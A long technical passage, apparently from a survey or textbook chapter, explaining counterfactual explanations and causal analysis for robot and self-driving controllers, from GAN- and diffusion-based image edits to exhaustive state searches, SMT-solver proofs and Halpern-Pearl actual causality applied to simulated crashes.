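The generator is an autoencoder, a network with a narrow middle. Its first half, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code. Its second half, the decoder, draws an image from the code. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. cGen learns to reproduce the input with a useful change, because its training minimises a loss with three parts:

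L = w₁ × (difference between the new image and the original) + w₂ × (how artificial the new image looks) + w₃ × (difference between the controller's output and the goal)

The second part comes from another network, the discriminator. It learns to tell generated images from training images, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator misclassifies as training images. A pair of networks trained this way is a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

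The other two parts closely resemble the two terms that Wachter and colleagues used to explain loan decisions. Smith and Ramamoorthy added the realism requirement, which makes the method plausible for cameras. This requirement penalizes a faint pixel pattern only if the discriminator detects it.

If closeness has too much weight, the generator returns the original image, and the controller still fails. Too much weight on realism allows any typical scene, even one unlike the original. If the goal has too much weight, the generator can produce whatever changes the controller's output, and the image may be unrecognizable.

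Fixed weights also tend to leave the job unfinished, just as a small λ left the rover short of its boundary. Suppose that the controller would succeed if an object were 9 centimetres closer, and that the loss squares both the distance the object moves in the drawing, x, and the distance that remains. Ignoring realism, the generator minimises w₁x² + w₃(9 − x)², and the minimum is at

x = 9w₃ / (w₁ + w₃)

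With equal weights, the object moves 4.5 centimetres. With w₁ = 0.8 and w₃ = 0.1, it moves one centimetre, and the controller still fails. Raising w₃ in steps would avoid this. In a real system, the parts of the loss have different units, so the weights alone do not show which part dominates. Somebody has to tune them and check that the controller's output reaches the goal.

Training cGen also requires the controller to be differentiable. To improve the generator, the training program has to calculate how the loss would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, and the third part of the loss depends on how the controller responds to those pixels. The program can calculate this for a neural network, but not usefully for a hand-written rule such as "reach if the object is within half a metre", because the rule's output is constant except for a jump at the threshold.

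Once trained, cGen produces a counterfactual in a single pass, whereas the method of Wachter and colleagues starts a new search for every case. Smith and Ramamoorthy also describe a variant that searches separately for each image, adjusting the latent code rather than the pixels until the controller's output approaches the goal. This takes longer but fits the counterfactual to each scene, and it can only return images that the decoder can generate.

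### A robot arm and an inspection robot

Smith and Ramamoorthy first tried cGen on handwritten digits and photographs of faces, where the goal is a different label. They then applied it to controllers, whose outputs are numbers.

One experiment used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, in a reaching task. The arm needed an object within a threshold distance to serve as a stepping stone. When the object was too far away, the robot failed, and cGen had to generate an image of a scene in which the robot would have succeeded. Such an image is easy to act on because it can show a person where to put the object.

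The PR2's real controller was not differentiable, so Smith and Ramamoorthy trained a neural network to imitate it. They then trained cGen against that network, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the three parts of the loss.

The other experiment again used the simulated Husky and a controller that outputs ten numbers. Changing this output is harder than changing a label, because the new image has to move all ten numbers towards the route the user wants. Generating the image automates what the operator did by hand with the green barrier.

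### Three controllers that noise could not separate

One experiment compares three controllers, trained on scenes with cones and barriers, with cones only, and with no obstacles. When Smith and Ramamoorthy added random noise to the images, all three responded in much the same way. But the controllers differed clearly when they calculated the counterfactual loss, which is the lowest loss cGen could reach, over ten scenarios.

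Adding noise to an image can fail to reveal such differences. Suppose an image has only two pixels, one showing the barrier and one showing bare floor, and a controller's output is a weighted sum of the two. Controller A gives the barrier pixel a weight of 3 and the floor pixel a weight of 4. The weights are 5 and 0 for controller B, and 0 and 5 for controller C. If each pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the output's standard deviation is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 5σ for all three controllers. But if removing the barrier changes its pixel by 1, the outputs of A, B and C change by 3, 5 and 0.

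Testing with small random noise measures how sensitive a controller is overall, but not what it is sensitive to. A deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum when the changes are small enough, so the same limitation can apply to it. The finding that noise tests miss differences between controllers is therefore believable, even though the experiment was small. The differences in counterfactual loss are harder to interpret.

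### Reading the loss as robustness

Smith and Ramamoorthy present their method as an alternative to measuring robustness by how well a controller rejects noise. They describe it as exploring the changes that might make the controller violate a requirement, but in their experiments they start from failures and look for changes that let the robot succeed.

The architecture also allows the reverse search, in which the tester starts from an image on which the robot succeeds and sets the goal to an output that would make it fail. Running both searches on the same three controllers would have shown whether those that need only small image changes to succeed also need only small changes to fail.

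The loss also reflects the limits of both the controller and the generator. It can be high because the robot would succeed only with a drastic change, or because a small change would be enough but cGen draws it badly or the discriminator scores it as unrealistic. When cGen is trained against a particular controller, comparing three controllers also means comparing three generators, one of which may have trained less well. Reporting the three parts of the loss separately would help.

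Another safeguard is to have the generator reproduce the original image unchanged and check that the model under test still makes the same decision. If it does not, the generator's own errors are enough to alter the outcome. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds this into a method for driving scenes. Before searching for a counterfactual, the method fits a latent code to the original photograph, and it judges the fit partly by whether the reconstruction produces the same internal activity in the driving model as the photograph.

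Requiring the images to be realistic also has a drawback. A discriminator learns what is realistic from its training images, so it penalises anything that those images lack. If no training scene contained a ramp, the discriminator will classify a picture of a ramp as artificial and the controller will receive a high loss, even though a ramp might be exactly what would have let the robot through.

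A generator may also remove objects that usually appear with the one being removed. If a parked forklift always stands beside the barrier in the training images, a generator that removes the barrier will tend to remove the forklift as well, because its training images never show one without the other. A person who moved the barrier away would leave the forklift where it was. This difference is an example of Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) raised this objection before cGen existed, pointing out that a generator trained on observed data reproduces the distribution of those data, while an intervention can produce a very different one.

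*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* proposes specifying the causal links explicitly and generating images from the altered causal model. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), which appeared in the same month as cGen, did this with a GAN. It acknowledges that the method requires accurate knowledge of the causal graph, that the generator may fail in unknown ways, and that the method is not suitable for deployment.

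The sample is also small. Ten scenarios are enough to establish a difference that appears every time, because if two controllers were equally good, one would win all ten comparisons only about once in 500 attempts. But a split of eight to two or wider would happen by chance about 11% of the time. There was also only one controller for each set of training scenes, a limitation that testing on more scenarios would not fix. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that two networks trained on the same data from different random starts can behave quite differently, so the differences between the three controllers may be partly luck. Ruling that out would require training several controllers on each set of scenes.

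In the PR2 experiment, cGen is trained using a network that imitates the real controller. The imitation may match the controller well on ordinary images but differ from it on the images cGen generates. Training encourages this because it rewards any image that changes the imitation's output, even when the change comes from the imitation's mistakes. A counterfactual found this way is therefore a prediction about the real controller, and the obvious test is to put the stepping stone where the image shows it and run the robot.

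The basic idea is good despite these objections, but they mean that the loss is not a margin in the same sense as the disk margin. The loss can suggest that two controllers differ, and in what kind of scene, although its value also depends on the generator, the weights and the training images.

### What newer generators can draw

In 2020 the generator was the weakest part of such a system. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), GANs are often unstable to train, and variational autoencoders, the main alternative at the time, tend to produce blurry images. Researchers have largely moved to diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. To make a counterfactual, a program adds some noise to the original photograph and then removes it, steering each step towards the output the user wants.

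Diffusion models also help with the problem of adversarial patterns. A method called ACE runs an adversarial attack on the image, but at each step it passes the altered image through a diffusion model before the classifier evaluates it. The diffusion model tends to remove whatever looks like noise, so the attack has to rely on changes that look like part of a photograph, which brings the result closer to an explanation.

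Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, adapted ACE to models that output a number. They worked with a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, but the same problem arose when cGen was applied to controllers. A classifier's decision flips at a boundary, so the search can stop as soon as it crosses. An estimated age, like a steering angle, has no such boundary, so the user has to choose a target value. If the target is far from the original estimate, reaching it takes larger changes to the image.

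When Ha and Bender penalized changes to pixels, the estimated age hardly moved, and they dropped the penalty from the version of their method that edits pixels. In another version, which searches a latent code as cGen's variant did, they kept a very small penalty on changes to the code. This suggests that the first part of cGen's loss can limit the changes needed to alter a controller's numerical outputs.

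They also trained a second age estimator to check the first. If a generated face really looks older, both should estimate a higher age. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates differed by an average of 0.26 on images from the pixel version and 0.18 on those from the latent version. Some of this difference may be normal between two networks, but gaps this large suggest that part of each change worked only on the model the search targeted. The same check would be valuable for a network that imitates a robot's controller.

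The latent version often added glasses when it had to make a young face look old. It also changed other features at the same time, so this only hinted that the estimator relied on glasses. Ha and Bender tested this by adding glasses to photographs with a separate image editor, which they instructed to change only the area around the eyes. The estimated age rose by seven years on average. It seems right to me to test robots the same way, using a generator to suggest what a controller might depend on and then a controlled edit to check whether it does.

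OCTET lets the user control each object in a driving scene. Its generator represents a street as up to 40 blobs. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, and a separate list for its appearance. OCTET measures the distance between two scenes as the sum of the absolute changes in all these numbers, which favours explanations that alter few objects. The user can also restrict the search to positions or to a single car. In one example, a model predicted that the car was free to move left. Zemni and colleagues found that the prediction would have changed if the cars parked on that side had been closer, or if the road had had a double line.

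These restrictions make the answers easier to read but less useful as measurements. *SAFE* (2023) points out that a search limited to features the user chose can end far from the decision boundary. The size of the change then overstates how much change is needed to flip the decision.

### Removing objects from photographs

The green barrier now has a photorealistic counterpart. Before choosing a path, some driving VLAs write a sentence of reasoning, for example that they will slow down for a pedestrian. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased the object each model named from every camera view that showed it, then ran the model again.

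Five people rated the output of three object-removal programs on a five-point scale, for realism and for how well each program had erased the object and preserved the rest of the scene. The best program, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. It can also erase shadows, reflections and glare. This matters because the model may respond to a shadow on the road as if the car were still there. The researchers discarded any case in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights.

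After the removals, the models stopped mentioning the missing objects, but their new paths did not always match their new reasoning. In one case, the model Alpamayo-1.5 changed its explanation while its path stayed about the same. Even on unedited scenes, this model's path ended on the side given in its reasoning in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. A robot's stated reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for changing the scene and observing what the robot does.

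Other systems can add objects as well as remove them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to propose changes that suit each scene, such as adding a pedestrian only where there is a crosswalk, and an image editor to make them. When the editor turned a green traffic light red, the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. The car's past motion and intended route stayed fixed, so the new image must have caused the change.

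It is less certain that the red light itself caused the change of plan, because editing the image may alter other parts of it too. Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits can confound their results. They also never let the car drive on from the edited scene, so the tests show that its plan changed but not that the outcome would. The same is true of the object removals by Manalu and colleagues.

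With editors like these, a tester no longer has to train a generator for each robot, as Smith and Ramamoorthy did. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) requests its edits to a robot's camera images in ordinary English. But a person or a language model must first think of what to change, which was also the operator's difficulty. cGen avoided this by searching for the change that would produce a given output.

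Automatic search with diffusion models still takes a lot of computation. *FiRe* (2026) explains that a classifier can only judge a clean image, so a program that steers the denoising has to work out repeatedly what the finished image would look like. *FiRe* predicts the clean image directly instead. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to move an image straight towards the desired class, and reports more realistic images with much less computation. Both methods explain classifiers, but they would save considerable computation for robots, because one minute of video at ten frames a second contains 600 images.

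### Edited images inside the loop

An edited image can explain a robot's failure, and a robot can also act on it. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) gave edited images to a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to put a carrot on a yellow plate while an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a doughnut lay nearby.

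A vision-language model first listed the objects that were irrelevant to the task. The program then blurred each one in turn and measured how much the arm's planned movement changed. If the movement changed by more than two millimetres, the program painted the object out of the image. This raised success rates by 20 to 40% across the tasks, nearly to the level the policies had reached without distractions.

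Because the objects stayed on the table and only the policy's input changed, the improvement is good evidence that the sight of the objects, rather than physical obstruction, had caused many of the failures. cGen was designed to produce this kind of answer, but here the robot also carried out the task.

The experiment also supports favoring small changes, as cGen does. In one trial, the program painted out the towel, the orange and the doughnut, and the arm succeeded. A version that skipped the sensitivity check also painted out the knife and the cup, and the arm failed. Hancock and colleagues chose selective editing partly because painting programs leave flaws, and each unnecessary edit adds another flaw that the policy may react to.

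A realistic generated image can still be misleading, because a few centimetres can decide whether the robot succeeds. In simulated tests described in *WorldFailBench* (2026), moving a cup from 20 to 24 centimetres away from its base position cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. An image that showed the cup four centimetres out of place could look right to any human judge and still give the wrong answer about whether the robot would succeed.

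A world model, which learns to predict what the robot will observe after given actions, could in principle extend a generated image into a whole run. The tester would change the first frame, let the policy act, and have the world model generate each frame that follows. *WorldFailBench* examined how well such models reproduce the failures of five policies by correlating the rates of each type of failure in the world models with those in reference runs. Two sets of reference runs correlated with each other at 0.81. A world model called DW05 reached 0.40, and another, Cosmos, was close to zero. Generated runs of this quality may suggest scenes worth testing, but they cannot yet establish whether a change would have let the robot succeed.

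## Exact and exhaustive searches over a controller's measured state

Many controllers take a short list of quantities as input, such as positions, speeds and the locations of objects, rather than images. A tester can change these numbers directly, without an image generator. If the list is short enough, the tester can try every small change in turn and so establish that no change smaller than the one found would have altered the action.

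### Searching outwards one step at a time

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for controllers that choose from a fixed set of actions. The user first describes the robot's situation as a list of factors. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their factors. Each step in a numerical factor, such as a row on a grid, adds one to the distance. Categorical factors, such as colour, have no order, so any change to one adds one.

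The search is breadth-first, so it covers all states one step from the actual one, then those two steps away, and so on. It runs the controller at each state. If the action is the same as in the actual state, the new state joins the "robustness region" and the search continues to its neighbours. If the action differs, the search records the state as a counterfactual and does not search beyond it. Because nearer states come first, the first counterfactuals found are the minimal ones.

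The rover that brakes whenever 3v − d is above 0 is a small example. Suppose its speed v is a whole number from 0 to 3 and its distance d from the wall is a whole number from 0 to 6. Its actual state is v = 1 and d = 5.

| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 3 | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake |
| v = 2 | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | drive |
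| v = 1 | brake | brake | brake | drive | drive | drive (start) | drive |
| v = 0 | drive | drive | drive | drive | drive | drive | drive |

Of the four neighbouring states, only v = 2, d = 5 makes the rover brake, so it is the one minimal counterfactual. If the search continues, it finds a region of 12 driving states with seven braking states along its edge.

The search is exhaustive only around one decision, so it never visits the other nine states. It would miss a fault that made the rover drive on at v = 3 and d = 1 (top speed, one metre from the wall), because every neighbour of that state brakes.

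The result also depends on the step size. If speed changes in steps of 0.5, the two nearest braking states are v = 2 with d = 5 and v = 1.5 with d = 4, each two steps away.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi-v3, a game in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and drives to another. It has 500 states, of which 404 can occur. They compared a network before training, halfway through and at the end. In one state the taxi is next to the passenger and should pick them up. The untrained network drove into a wall, and its region had nine unrelated states. Both trained networks picked up the passenger, with a region of three states that differed only in the destination, as expected, since the passenger could be going to any of the other three landmarks.

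In another state, the taxi had to drive south towards a distant passenger. The half-trained network drove north, and its region contained only one state. The fully trained network drove south, and its region contained 125 states. A large region is therefore good for some actions and bad for others, so its size can't be used as a robustness score until someone has worked out how large the region should be.

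The number of controller runs depends on how far the search has to go. With two numerical factors, 61 states lie within five steps of the start (ignoring limits on their ranges). With eight factors there are 13,073, and with twenty there are 982,729. A shortened version of STACHE stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals. If one of them is a single step away, the search needs only 41 runs even with twenty factors, so fragile decisions take fewer runs to explain than stable ones.

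### A fast stand-in for continuous commands

A thruster's force, like a steering angle, has no boundary at which the command flips. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, handled such controllers with a simpler model that imitates the network. Their linear model tree splits the possible states into regions by a series of thresholds, such as whether the speed is above 2, and has a linear formula for the commands in each region. The search has three steps:

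1. Rank the regions by how many branches of the tree separate them from the one containing the actual state.
2. In each region in turn, look for a state that is close to the actual one, changes few inputs and produces a very different command.
3. Give that state to the real network and record its command.

They tried this on a pendulum that a network balances with one continuous command, and on a vessel that docks using three thrusters and eight measurements. The trees had 220 and 312 regions, respectively. Finding a counterfactual took an average of 0.21 seconds for the pendulum and 0.036 seconds for the vessel, fast enough to use while the robot is running.

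Because of the third step, the explanation is always true of the network. But the search uses the tree to find the state, and it may miss a nearer one because the tree copies the network imperfectly and its ranking of regions can be misleading. If the first threshold is at a distance of 5 metres, 4.9 and 5.1 metres lie on opposite sides of the tree, and a search starting at 4.9 will try every other region on its own side before it crosses over. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that better counterfactuals may exist, so a distance found this way is only an upper bound on the smallest change.

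### States that could not have occurred

Freely changing the pendulum's measurements could also produce impossible states. The inputs included the horizontal and vertical position of the pendulum's tip, which always lies on a circle. Changing only one coordinate moves the tip off the circle, unless it lands on the mirror-image point. A search that prefers to change few inputs makes impossible states more likely. When Gjærum and colleagues replaced the two coordinates with the pendulum's angle, every counterfactual was possible. They expect it to be much harder to ensure this for the vessel.

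Some possible states differ little from the actual one but take several actions to reach. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) illustrates this with a grid game in which an agent has to shoot a dragon along a clear line. Deleting a tree that blocks the line is a single edit, but the agent would have to walk to the tree and chop it down. RACCER therefore searches over sequences of actions. It favours sequences that are short, that the agent would probably choose, and that reliably end in a state where the agent takes the action the user asked about.

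All of RACCER's counterfactuals in this game obeyed the rules and produced the requested action. For a rival method that generates the altered state directly, 76% of counterfactuals obeyed the rules and 58% produced the action. But RACCER found a counterfactual for only 75% of requests. In 80 of the 123 failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

Unreachable states are still worth testing when the concern is a faulty sensor. For other purposes, reachability matters, but *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it is unclear how to efficiently estimate how easily an agent can get from one state to another.

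### Proofs that cover a whole range

At 5 metres from the wall, the rover brakes only above a speed of about 1.67, so it does not brake at any speed between 0 and 1.6. Algebra can prove this for the whole range, which trying states one by one cannot do. Programs called SMT solvers automate this kind of reasoning. Given a set of conditions, a solver looks for values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

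In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) used a solver to explain multi-step runs of neural-network controllers. They looked for the smallest set of inputs that, if held at their actual values, guarantees the same actions whatever the other inputs are. For the rover at v = 1 and d = 5, that set must contain both readings, because changing either one could make it brake.

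Their method also uses the rules of motion to discard impossible changes. If the rover is 5 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second, it will be 4 metres away a second later. A reading of 2 metres then would make it brake, but no run with the same first readings could produce it.

On a grid-navigation task with eight inputs and runs of up to 14 steps, the best method tested found a smallest set in 99.7% of cases, in 39 seconds on average. Giving the solver the whole run at once worked in 30% of cases, even with a time limit of three hours per step. Explaining each step separately took four seconds but gave sets about five times as large, because it ignored how one step constrains the next. The problems were small, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

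Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a solver-based tool called soid for investigating accidents. It analyses the entire program, including the code around the learned model, and works out the conditions under which the program takes each possible path. The investigator chooses a moment from the logs and a range of alternatives, and can then ask whether the program would have acted in a stated way in at least one of those alternatives (a "might" question) or in all of them (a "would" question).

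In their main example, a simulated car without the right of way enters a junction because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car. They penalised the "standard" one heavily for crashing but also rewarded it for speed, rewarded the "impatient" one only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" one mainly for crashes. All three drove into the junction, so the crash itself could not tell them apart. The solver's answers could:

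| Car | Might it have waited if the signal had been different? | Might it have waited if the other car's position could also differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The first question took about eight seconds for each car. The second took between two and five minutes, because the position could be any number in a range.

The pathological car's answers fit a driver who waits for another car to pull out and then hits it. Judson and colleagues compare this to a trial, where a court must also infer a person's purpose from their actions, and they do not claim that the car has intentions in any deeper sense. But the answers only distinguish between explanations the investigator has thought of. A car that ignored turn signals but gave way to any vehicle that came close could produce the same "no" and "yes" without any tendency to seek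 crashes. The solver proves what the car would have done, but the investigator would need to ask more questions to narrow down why.

The tool also has no model of the car's surroundings, so it cannot determine whether waiting would have prevented the crash. It assumes that the logs are accurate and that the program has no randomness, and the 2023 version did not support deep neural networks.

### Changing the actions to change the outcome

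A changed action need not change the outcome, as when the rover braked early and still stopped safely. In an empty six-by-six room, Elashkin and Grumberg found a state where the agent moved forward but almost any change to the state made it turn, and they called the decision brittle. That brittleness may have had little effect on the outcome, since turning a little earlier might have added only a move or two.

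Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for changes to the actions themselves. Given a recorded run, they look for the most similar sequence of actions that would have earned a higher total score. This is a different question from the earlier ones, since it concerns what the controller should have done, not what it would have done in another state. They measure the difference between the recorded actions a and the new actions a′ as

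D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

where the sum runs over the time steps and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The measure is relative, so raising an insulin dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2, while raising one from 0.02 to 0.04 adds about 1. It treats actions near zero harshly. With δ = 0.01, moving a thruster from 0 to 0.5 adds 50.

Trying every sequence of continuous actions is impossible, so Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximise the score minus λD, where λ sets how heavily departures from the original are penalised. This one policy provides counterfactuals for many runs. The user can also fix the policy's behaviour in certain states, for example by requiring it to follow a doctor's rule when blood glucose is low.

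One hour of simulated diabetes treatment scored 12.8. An alternative sequence of doses, with a D of 1.13, raised the score to 13.7 while following a rule to give 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. In Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, the method found a better sequence for 81% of test runs. This fell to 31% when the engines had to stay off at low sideways speeds.

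The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because rerunning the original policy beat the recorded score in 61% of cases. Any improvement counted, however small. The new runs also draw their own random events, so a higher score can be partly luck. In Pearl's terms, the method tests an intervention rather than a counterfactual. A learned policy also doesn't guarantee the smallest change. Dong adds, in AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), that scoring whole runs may give the training too little detail in long tasks.

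Stronger guarantees are available when states and actions are discrete. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes methods for searching for alternative runs that differ from the original in at most k actions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) finds the smallest k that guarantees a chosen expected score. For each k, it calculates the best score the agent can guarantee under every counterfactual model in a range.

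For the rover whose gentle braking failed on loose ground, the range of models might include one in which firm braking would have worked and one in which it would have failed. Firm braking at that moment is then not guaranteed to work, so any guarantee has to come from another change, such as approaching more slowly.

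## Simulator experiments that remove objects to find what caused a crash

When a simulated car swerves past several obstacles and hits another, an engineer can test which of them caused the crash by removing some, running the simulation again and checking whether the car still crashes. But if two obstacles were each enough to send the car off course, it will still crash when only one of them is removed, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

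Philosophers and computer scientists call the study of what caused a particular event "actual causality". It differs from the study of general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer", which do not explain why a particular person fell ill.

### The "but for" test and where it fails

In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lawyers use the same idea in the "but for" test, under which faulty brakes are a cause of an accident if it would not have happened but for the brakes.

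*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example to show why this test is not enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it broke the bottle.

Lewis's answer was to look for a chain of events, each depending on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins who agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. One pulls the trigger, and the other notices and doesn't shoot. By the time the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. The bottle case has no such chain, because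 Billy's rock is in the air for as long as Suzy's is. If her rock were removed at any point in its flight, the bottle would still break.

A different difficulty arises when two events each would have been enough to cause the outcome. If lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down, neither passes the test, because the forest would have burned without it. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about such cases, so he did not use them to test his theory. Engineers cannot set them aside as readily, because on a crowded track there can easily be more than one way for a car to end up in the same crash.

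Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the "but for" test but let the tester change some other facts of the case before applying it. If there had been no lightning, the forest would have burned only with the match, so the match is a cause. The lightning is a cause for the same reason. Without restrictions, this test would also make Billy's throw a cause, since whether the bottle broke would have depended on his throw if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits the bottle and rule out changes that interfere with the process that actually produced the effect.

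Halpern's 2015 version has a simpler restriction, which lets the tester hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives if she does not throw and Billy's rock does not hit it, as actually happened. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. In the forest, the trees survive only if both the lightning and the match are removed, so the two together are the cause and each is part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself.

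All these judgments about cause depend on the model used. Halpern and Pearl point out that oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire if the model leaves it out or treats it as background.

### Turning a crash into a causal model

In June 2026, researchers at King's College London and Rice University applied this theory to a simulated car driven by a neural network (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*). *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) had already used Halpern and Pearl's models on machines with learned components, though the 2026 paper describes the theory's earlier practical use as explaining simpler systems such as image classifiers.

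The car drives along a winding track scattered with round obstacles in a simulator called LiteRacer. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, gives the network an image of the track around the car. The network sets the car's acceleration and how quickly its steering turns.

The causal model has one on/off variable for each obstacle and one for the outcome, which is on if a run ends in the same way as the original crash. The simulator determines the outcome in place of the equations in a structural causal model, so nobody needs to understand how the network works internally. The model treats the shape of the track as a fixed background condition, so a sharp bend cannot be a cause in this model, however much it contributed to the crash.

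A car meets its obstacles one after another, whereas an image classifier receives its whole input at once. If the car crashes halfway along the track, its lidar has never detected the obstacles near the end. Those obstacles cannot have influenced its steering, so Elimelech and colleagues exclude them from any explanation. The obstacles still belong in the model, because a car that gets past the original crash site may reach them.

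The model also has to record the outcome in enough detail. In one example, Elimelech and colleagues removed an obstacle and the car crashed into a different one. If the model recorded only "crash" or "no crash", the removed obstacle would seem irrelevant. They therefore classify crashes by the obstacle the car hits, so this rerun counts as a different failure. As with Billy's rock in the Suzy and Billy example, the other obstacle did its damage only once the first was out of the way, and a more detailed description of the outcome is enough to tell the two cases apart.

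The description of the outcome can also be too detailed. If the outcome were defined as the car's exact path, removing almost any obstacle would shift the path slightly and produce a different outcome, and no smaller set of obstacles would reproduce the original.

### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when the tester removes all the others. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set has the same effect. Elimelech and colleagues searched only for sufficient explanations. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, October 2026) added the necessary explanation, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash.

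In their main example, the car hits obstacle 6. The results of removing obstacles are as follows:

| Obstacles removed | Does the car still hit obstacle 6? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| All except 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 3 | Yes |
| Only 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing both 1 and 3 leaves both sets incomplete, and the car no longer hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 1 and 3 are therefore a necessary explanation, although they could not have caused the crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but an engineer would learn nothing from that.

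Obstacles 1 and 3 play the same part as the lightning and the match. Together, they are a cause of the crash under Halpern's 2015 definition. No obstacle affects the position of any other, so holding the rest at their actual values makes no difference, and a cause in his sense is just a necessary explanation. The term "necessary explanation" is a little misleading, because neither obstacle is necessary individually: the crash would happen with either one alone.

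The two kinds of explanation have different uses. An engineer can generate more examples of a rare failure by keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place and varying everything else. To find out what would have prevented the failure, the engineer needs the necessary explanation.

Removing at least one obstacle from every sufficient explanation always prevents the crash, because any set of obstacles that produces the crash must contain a minimal set that also produces it. But this may remove more obstacles than necessary. An obstacle can divert a car away from a collision as well as into one, so removing a single obstacle may put the car on a safer line even though every obstacle in a sufficient explanation is still on the track. Yaacov and colleagues therefore use separate reruns to find the sufficient explanations and the minimal sets of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash.

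Both definitions concern only the original crash. If the car misses obstacle 6 after the removal but then hits something else, the removal still counts as a necessary explanation. Anyone who wants the car to finish the course has to check for that separately.

### How much responsibility an obstacle has

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, introduced a measure of how important a cause is. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, but if five voters had switched sides, each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(5 + 1), or one sixth. After a 6–5 win, every winning vote is already decisive, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of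 1.

An obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if no necessary explanation does. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of one half. If the two sufficient explanations in the example were the only ones, obstacle 5 would have a responsibility of 1, because removing it would leave both incomplete.

The measure does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of one tenth.

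### What the search costs

Fifteen obstacles form 32,768 possible combinations, and each test takes a simulated drive. Elimelech and colleagues use responsibility to decide which combinations to try first:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles, running the car once for each group.
2. Keep the smallest groups whose removal changed the outcome, and use them to estimate each obstacle's responsibility.
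3. Starting with no candidate obstacles on the track, put them back in order of responsibility until the original crash happens.
4. Test the subsets of the obstacles now on the track, to find the smallest that still reproduces the crash.

To find a necessary explanation, the program instead removes obstacles from the full scene in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens. It then checks whether removing fewer obstacles would also prevent it.

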